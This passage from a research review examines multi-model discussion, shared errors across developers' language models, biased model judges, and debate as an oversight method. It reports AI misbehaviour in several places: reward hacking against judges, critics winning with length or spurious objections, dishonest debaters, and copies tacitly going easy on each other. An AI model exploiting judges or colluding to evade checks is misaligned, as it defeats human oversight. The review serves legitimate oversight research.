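The experiments in the same paper roughly fit this prediction. Across seven tests, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72% alone, and a vote among five copies averaged 77%. When the copies discussed the questions before voting, they averaged 74% after two rounds and 71% after five. The whole gap between voting and the two-round discussion came from the simple arithmetic test. On the other six tests, both averaged about 73%. For Llama-3.1-8B, voting stayed ahead of discussion even without the arithmetic test.

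Discussion did slightly better in the experiments of Batra and colleagues, improving on the initial vote by about 1 point for Qwen and Gemma, with no clear gain for Llama. However, it also made unanimous wrong answers more common, by 3 to 7 points compared with copies that reconsidered alone. To measure the lost independence, the researchers used the correlation ρ between the copies' successes and failures:

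effective number of voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three copies count as three effective voters if they err independently and as one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, there were 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.7 to 2.1 when the copies reconsidered alone. Their final unanimity is therefore hardly better evidence that an answer is correct than a single copy's answer would be.

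### Do mixed groups escape the argument?

The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that an agent gives every answer it reads the same weight, however good the argument for it. The second is that the answers it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. Copies of one model that all read each other satisfy the second assumption, but models from different developers often don't, which is the usual reason for expecting mixed groups to do better.

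That objection is correct for individual members. Imagine a strong model with an 80% belief in the right answer and a weak one with 40%, each with a count of 5. After each has read both answers, the strong model's expected belief is 74% and the weak one's is 46%. The weak model gains as much as the strong one loses, so the average is still 60%. Choi and colleagues extend their proof to unlike agents by showing that a measure of the whole group's belief stays level even when its members' beliefs change. They tested such groups only by giving copies of one model different roles, such as doctor or lawyer, which is a weak substitute for models from different developers.

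*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that starting with more varied answers makes it more likely that some model has the right one, but doesn't make discussion favour it. Discussion favours right answers only if they have more influence than wrong ones, for example because models express more confidence when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes to give right answers more influence by training models to criticise each other's answers more accurately. Both approaches address the first assumption, and neither needs a mixed group.

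The first assumption isn't strictly true even for ordinary copies. In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, copies with a wrong answer switched to a right one 33% of the time when at least one other copy had it. Copies with a right answer switched to a wrong one 24% of the time, after adjusting for how many others supported their first answer. Discussion therefore favoured right answers, and individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 46% when copies read each other's reasoning, compared with 42% when they reconsidered alone. Over the full set of questions, however, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether or not the copies read each other's reasoning, and the discussion used 57% more text.

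### When a weaker member drags the group down

A strong model can also lose an argument when it is right. Hao and colleagues showed copies of GPT-4o four answers from others and varied how many were correct. The copies answered correctly 14% of the time when one of the four answers was correct, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were. One expert among several weaker models may therefore have little influence unless the group knows who the expert is.

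*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared groups that mixed two models with groups made up of copies of one model. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed group did worse than the better of the two single-model groups. The largest loss was on hard arithmetic problems, where copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 59%, copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, and the two models together scored 34%. Models in mixed groups were no less inclined to defer than models grouped with their own copies.

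In an exception on the same test, Llama-only groups scored 39%, groups of only Ministral-3-8B, from the French developer Mistral, scored 21%, and groups mixing the two scored 62%. If the models' effects added up, this mix would have scored about 30% and the other mix about 49%, so the pair effects are roughly +32 and −15 points. Because these effects are so large, point in opposite directions and come from one test with small models, the test needs repeating before anyone relies on them.

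Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) got a less dramatic result with a larger group in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*. Seven agents discussed 100 difficult exam questions, stopping once their answers were similar enough. Groups running only Qwen2.5-7B scored 54%, compared with 47% for Llama-3.1-8B and 45% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The mixed group scored 51%, slightly above the average of the three but no better than a single Qwen answering alone. Mixing models could therefore be a hedge for someone who doesn't know which model is best, but using copies of the best one would work better.

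### When variety is the aim

Mixing developers seems more useful when a group is supposed to produce a range of views or ideas. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) gave seven evaluators value perspectives, such as security or simplicity, and had them rank policy options. When all seven ran the same model, their first choices clustered heavily on one option. With a different model for each evaluator, the measure of clustering fell from 71% to 46% on a child welfare question and from 46% to 23% on a housing question.

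The evaluators read a debate about the options but never saw each other's rankings, so they couldn't defer to one another. Some of the extra variety may also come from models that didn't keep to their assigned perspective. For instance, the evaluator running Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was supposed to prioritise security but often based its arguments on performance instead.

Discussion removes some of the variety that mixing models provides. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) put models from five families into one group and compared discussion with voting on two tests of creative problem-solving. Discussion raised the quality score from 79 to 86 on the first test and from 79 to 84 on the second, but lowered the diversity score from 3.41 to 3.29 on the first and from 2.89 to 2.63 on the second. A modified discussion procedure, designed to preserve variety, raised diversity above that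 of voting on both tests while keeping nearly all of the quality gain.

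## Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes

When a company uses one developer's model to check another's, the check misses an error if both models give the same wrong answer. Models may share many errors even when they answer separately, and discussion adds to the problem by making their answers more alike.

### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. There are three wrong options, so they pick the same one a third of the time, or on 1.3% of all questions. Now suppose both are wrong on 12% of questions and give the same answer on 60% of those. They share a wrong answer on 7.2% of all questions, and they don't disagree on any of these.

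| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 9% |

Raw agreement is a poor measure of this overlap, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for that:

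similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the example, the models agree on 79.2% of questions and would agree on 65.3% by chance, so their similarity is 0.40. Independent models score 0, and models that always agree score 1. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Many studies instead use the error correlation, which the previous section used to calculate the number of effective voters. This correlation does not depend on which wrong answer a model chose. Here the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

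Both calculations of chance are rough because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimates chance from how often other models' wrong answers coincide. That is a better way to tell whether two models are unusually alike. But when one model checks another's answer, the check fails if both choose the same wrong option, even if most other models would choose it too.

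### Accuracy and developer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

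The researchers then estimated what makes two models more likely to agree on wrong answers. On the first leaderboard, which includes many proprietary models, having the same developer added 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On the second, which has only open models, having the same developer added about 7 points, compared with 5 for accuracy. In a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, accuracy had a larger effect than having the same developer.

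Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 open models. They grouped models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

### Current models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. At these error rates, when one model is wrong, another would also be wrong roughly six times in ten. By the formula for effective voters, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

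Choosing models from different developers did not visibly reduce the correlation between their errors. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among the Gemini models. These figures are imprecise because a model that is right 92% of the time makes only about 32 errors in 400 pairs.

Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the official answers. Suppose 4% of those answers were wrong, and each model had a real error rate of 4%, with errors independent of the other models'. The models would then appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.45. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong official answers had a small effect, but they tested weaker models that made many more errors of their own. As models improve, wrong official answers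 make up more of their apparent errors, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and similarity.

Labeling errors can't explain all of the shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The official answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models were wrong about a third of the time, too often for a few bad labels to matter much, and their errors overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent voters. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of the errors on those items, the models wrongly chose contradiction.

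Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no system that selects one of their answers could have solved those 17. Multiple-choice tests can hide such shared failures, because in a large group some model will probably guess right. When Chen asked difficult science questions without answer options, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them.

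### What a second developer adds

Other studies do find some benefit from mixing developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, used 21 differently configured judges and reports an error correlation of 0.53 within model families (related models from one developer) and 0.34 between families. Chen's panel of 15 models showed a smaller difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

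A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong:

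shared errors = p₁ × p₂ + correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. The figures from Hossain and colleagues show how much these rates matter. Their small open models had an error correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models, but were wrong 34% of the time. According to the formula, a small model would still repeat about 45% of a leading model's errors, while another leading model would repeat about 60%. The small model would also wrongly dispute about a third of the leading model's correct answers. A checker that is independent but often wrong therefore catches somewhat more errors but also raises many false alarms.

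The best pairing may also depend on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Forecasting errors tend to correlate because a surprising event misleads all forecasters at once, but the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A firm choosing one model to check another should therefore measure how much their errors overlap on the kind of question it needs answered.

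Detecting shared errors normally requires known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some without them. They ask two models, for example, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error, because only one of the claims is true. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for how many errors they share.

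### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort the grades that one model gives another, because a model acting as judge is likely to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from their own developer.

Goel and colleagues used nine models as judges to mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 51% to 41%. Yet Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen model's written answers as correct, and only 67% of Llama's. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Preventing a judge from marking its own answers is therefore not enough to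 make its marking fair.

Judges may also prefer text that resembles what they would write. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families choose between pairs of responses that never included the judge's own. A judge might favour its own family's responses because they are better, so the researchers compared how much support the same responses got from different judges. Each family's responses got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three.

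The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. Sensitivity to response order was a worse flaw than family preference, as the judges reversed their choice in 55% of cases when the two responses were swapped.

Newer judges may be less biased. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges and found that neither consistently favored its own developer's models. On one of the two scores, though, each judge rated its own developer's model 5 or 6 points higher than the other judge did, while both gave Claude the same rating. This gap is about as large as the effect Awuni and colleagues found. The other score showed no such pattern, so it is still unclear whether newer judges are less biased.

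### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* compared the meaning of models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. On its similarity scale, answers to unrelated prompts score 0.1 to 0.2, while different models' answers to the same prompt average between 0.71 and 0.82. In advertisements for phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

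But unrelated prompts are a weak comparison, because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, so models at the lower end of the original range were hardly more alike than answers with different ideas. Answers in the original study still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as those answers did, so some excess similarity remained.

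Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Neither study measured how often people would choose a river, so it is unclear whether the models' answers are unusually uniform.

Similar answers to open-ended questions are a poor guide to whether two models make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou collected open-ended answers from 38 models and recorded their wrong answers on ten sets of test questions. At equal accuracy, pairs whose open-ended answers were closer in meaning did not clearly share more errors.

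Similarity in how models put their text together was a better guide to whether they made the same mistakes. The measure was how much better two answers compress together than separately, after removing the effects of length and character frequencies. Pairs of models that were less similar by this measure shared somewhat fewer errors. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally accurate models. The gain is modest, but choosing the groups did not require an answer key.

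### Possible causes

Overlap in training text may explain why models share errors as well as default answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large collections of training text often contain many factual errors, which models may reproduce. Similar training methods may also lead to shared errors, as may training on other models' outputs, whether developers do so deliberately or because those outputs have spread across the web. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that agreement alone can't separate such causes, or even show that the models didn't reason independently.

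*Is Convergence Inevitable?* reports that different models' answers were already very similar after training on example answers, before any training on rewards. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that later training on preferences made the answers still more alike in meaning. But these results concern similar answers rather than shared errors. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models reward-based training, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Reward-based training is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the overlap among leading models, though much larger training runs might have a different effect.

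The difficulty of the questions seems to explain little of why models make the same mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for their small models, the correlation among leading models on the first test hardly changed. The adjustment may miss questions that are hard only for strong models in some particular way. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and it explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters on the main test.

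On multiple-choice questions, models could also share errors if several of them favoured the same answer letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the answer options for 24 models and found such a pattern, but it came mostly from one very small model.

There is less evidence on whether models pick up errors from each other. Kim and colleagues found one suspicious pair, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 from the company Writer. On the questions both got wrong, about 22% of the total, they chose the same answer 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models, but similar training methods alone are unlikely to produce such a close match, so the two are probably connected more directly. For ordinary pairs, a controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train two copies of a model, including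 another developer's outputs in the training data for only one, and count the errors each copy shares with that developer's model.

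## Debate before a judge as a check on AI answers

In a judged debate, an opponent searches for errors, so the judge only has to recognise a mistake once a debater has pointed it out. The judge may therefore know less than either debater.

### Why honesty should win in theory

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to win.

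"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows the one point the agents still dispute, so the judge doesn't have to compare every possible destination.

The same narrowing works for calculations. Suppose an agent claims there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Its opponent asks how many lie below 500 and how many above. The two counts must add up to 170, so at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks that half and asks again. After about ten steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge can reject the total by checking whether that number is prime, without counting the primes.

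Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If both agents play perfectly, the first agent wins if it has an opening statement after which it has an answer to every possible reply, and so on until the judge rules in its favour. If the debate can run long enough, a judge with time only for simple checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge working alone could settle only problems it can solve quickly.

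The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its own computing power is limited.

Neither result shows that honesty wins in real debates. That depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It also depends on a judge who can rule correctly on the last point in dispute, and on debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger agent might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. The agents' rewards must also stay opposed, because if both were rewarded for seeming honest, they could support each other's lies.

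"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) describes an experiment in which two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, also a program, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59% of the time. When the debaters chose them, the honest debater won 89% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74% if the liar could change its answer. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested only how debaters select evidence, not how they argue.

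### When a critic helps the judge

In 2024 experiments with language models, debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote, but it helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Some of the early benefit therefore came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking.

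In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model from the same developer then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and no critic replies.

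The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it never identifies a wrong one.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
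| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped the judge only in the three pairs, out of five, where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could on its own. Having a stronger debater did not guarantee a gain. The second Qwen pair had a wider gap in ability than the first, 13 points compared with 9, yet the judge gained nothing.

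The judges in the two failing pairs also checked less once a critic had spoken. In the cases it judged correctly, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy but 16% to 31% in debates, where it mostly reported the critic's objection as testimony. Both problems appeared in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

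Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, each wrong solution that is approved teaches the model to produce more like it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and adding the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. These judges seem to have benefited from a competent second opinion rather than from long exchanges that narrow a dispute step by step, which in theory give debate its power.

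### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

A model rewarded by a judge gradually learns what the judge wrongly approves, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge.

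The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solution's author received the share of votes in favour as its reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the share of votes against. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the author got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6%, and then the solutions got worse while rewards kept rising. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy held steady afterward. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). Some of the stability may be due to slower training rather than the critic. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the author's role, so reward hacking would probably have developed more slowly anyway.

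In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of between 50 and 150 words, although a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a real flaw. The author and the critic were the same model, so the rules can favour one role even when the debaters have equal ability.

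Kenton and colleagues also report a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suspect the results differed because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its tasks before training. Rebuttals may also matter more in training than they did for Elasky and colleagues. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, adding a reply from the answer's author offset the effect.

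### People and models as judges

Irving and colleagues intended the judges to be human, but most experiments use models because they are cheaper. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

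People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Under consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the debate group started lower and ended only modestly above 50%. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to rule out chance as the reason their final scores differed. Another group that read debates improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, a gain in the same direction but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

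The researchers tested model judges with and without a prompt that gave them a belief about the topic. The belief was true in half of the cases and false in the other half. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No belief in the prompt | True or false belief in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 52% → 53% |
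| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60% |

The paper's title overstates the difference between people and models. When the prompt included no belief, the models already answered most questions correctly and had little room to improve. When it included one, they started at about the same level as people, and two of the five improved significantly. The results for the small Gemma-3-4B are a clearer reason for caution, since reading debates reduced its accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%.

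Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge from the debaters' own developer and the only one in the table whose accuracy fell by more than 2 points. The drop could be chance, but judges tend to overrate models that make mistakes similar to their own, so it would be worth testing whether debaters mislead a judge from their own developer more easily.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. When people read a debate and then voted, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Discussing the debate before deciding did not help.

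For models, the effect of discussion depended on which models were on the panel. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during discussion in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which could be chance, and rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the Claude panels, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

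This is some of the better evidence for combining models from different developers, although it concerns judges, not debaters. It doesn't isolate the effect of mixing developers, because the judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, and some of the models were better judges than Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with.

### Cooperation between rival models

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used debaters from different developers. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. From three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions, they kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and one was right.

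In the debate version, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the two models worked together to find the right answer. At each turn they looked for the crux, meaning the premise or step that caused their disagreement, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then gave the verdict. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

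| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |
| Both models argue separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Cooperation clearly beat debate, but judges were right slightly less than half the time after a debate. Because one of the two answers was always right, tossing a coin between them would have done better. Always accepting the answer from Claude or Kimi would have beaten both cooperation and debate on average. Cooperation did better than that only for GLM and Kimi, by about 3 points.

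The judge also did very little in the cooperative version. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both models settle on a wrong answer, which the judge will almost certainly accept.

Accuracy therefore depended on whether models gave up wrong answers and kept right ones. We can calculate how often each model switched from a right answer, and how often from a wrong one, using the frequencies that Jiang and colleagues report.

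| | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o almost always switched to the other model's answer, whether or not its own was right. Kimi was the most selective about when to switch, which helps explain why cooperation worked better for its pair. As in most discussion experiments, the models never reconsidered their answers alone, so they may have made some of these switches for reasons other than deference.

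With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strength, adding GPT-4 as a stronger judge. Cooperation scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the two stronger ones. These differences are small and come from only three judges, but they make sense, because a better judge can make better use of a debate, while the result of cooperation hardly depends on the judge.

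Cooperation helps most when the judge can't follow the argument, which is also when the judge is least able to notice that both models are wrong or that one is dishonest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that neither method protects against a fundamentally dishonest model.

They had no pairs of copies for comparison either, so their results can't show whether two developers are better than one.

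### What a second developer might add

The main argument for using a proposer and critic from different developers is that a critic with the same blind spots as the proposer won't alert the judge to the proposer's mistakes. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments mostly erred by approving wrong solutions rather than by inventing flaws. A critic from another developer might approve fewer wrong solutions, but probably not many fewer, because leading models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues couldn't measure this benefit because they excluded every question on which the two models agreed.

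*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests a related setup without a separate judge, in which one model defends an answer and another challenges it, then accepts or rejects it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) re-analyses some of these runs, counting how often the challenger accepted an answer that the defender had never revised.

| Answers from | Checked by | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
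|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Graduate science | 54% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Graduate science | 67% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Harder expert questions | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harder expert questions | 73% | 37% |

On the harder questions, GPT-5.5 paired with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a useful signal about whether an answer was correct, while Claude Sonnet paired with Haiku did not. The models in the first pair come from different developers, but they are also much stronger, which alone could explain the difference. Even that pair accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

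Shared mistakes may be harder to catch than lies. In a further test, the researchers gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 30 of these 396 defences (8%), compared with 7 of the 47 answers (15%) that Sonnet had got wrong by itself. The second group is small and probably contains harder questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the worry that debate theory addresses lying, while the errors a checker misses are often ones it would have made too.

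The second argument for mixing developers is that two copies of the same model might tacitly go easy on each other. The opposed payoffs are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the models are trying to win, and a model that merely reads "your goal is to convince the judge" in its prompt has nothing at stake. Debaters from rival developers might be less likely to go easy on each other, though sellers running different developers' models sometimes kept prices high without communicating. This argument is still conjecture for debate, since neither Jiang and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues tested for tacit agreement.

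One advantage of using two copies of the same model is that they start with equal ability. One developer can also train them together, as Kenton and colleagues did. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make intentional lies easy to discover. Rival companies are unlikely to give each other that access.

When the rules let debaters concede, mixed pairs also risk ending the debate too early. A model that gives way easily, as GPT-4o did, may concede before the judge has heard the best case for its answer. Assigning fixed sides prevents this, but then a model may have to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argue better for a position they already hold. That should favor the correct answer when the models believe it.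 But if both hold the same false belief, the one assigned the correct answer will probably argue less well.

### Unequal skill and swapped sides

Debaters from different developers may also differ in how persuasive they are. An invented example shows what this does to a judge's accuracy. Suppose that between equally skilled debaters, the honest side wins 75% of the time. Its odds are 3 to 1, which we can take as the advantage of having the truth on its side. Skill then multiplies or divides those odds:

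odds that the honest side wins = advantage of truth × (skill of honest debater / skill of opponent)

If defending the truth triples a debater's odds of winning, and one debater's greater skill also triples its odds, the judge's accuracy depends on which debater is honest. When the more skilled debater defends the truth, the odds that the judge chooses correctly are 9 to 1, or 90%. When the less skilled debater defends it, they are 1 to 1, or 50%. If each debater defends the truth half the time, the judge is right in 70% of debates.

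| Skill ratio | Better debater is honest | Worse debater is honest | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 9 | 96% | 25% | 61% |

The loss is larger than the gain because the honest side already had a 75% chance of winning. That chance can rise by at most 25 points with a skilled ally but can fall by up to 75 against a skilled opponent.

If the better debater always had the right answer, researchers would report an accuracy of 90% and might conclude that debate works very well. If it always had the wrong answer, they would report 50% and conclude that debate is useless. Having each debater argue both sides of every question separates the effect of truth from the effect of skill. The two accuracies correspond to odds of 9 and 1. The square root of their product is 3, which is the advantage of truth, and the square root of their ratio is also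 3, which is the skill ratio.

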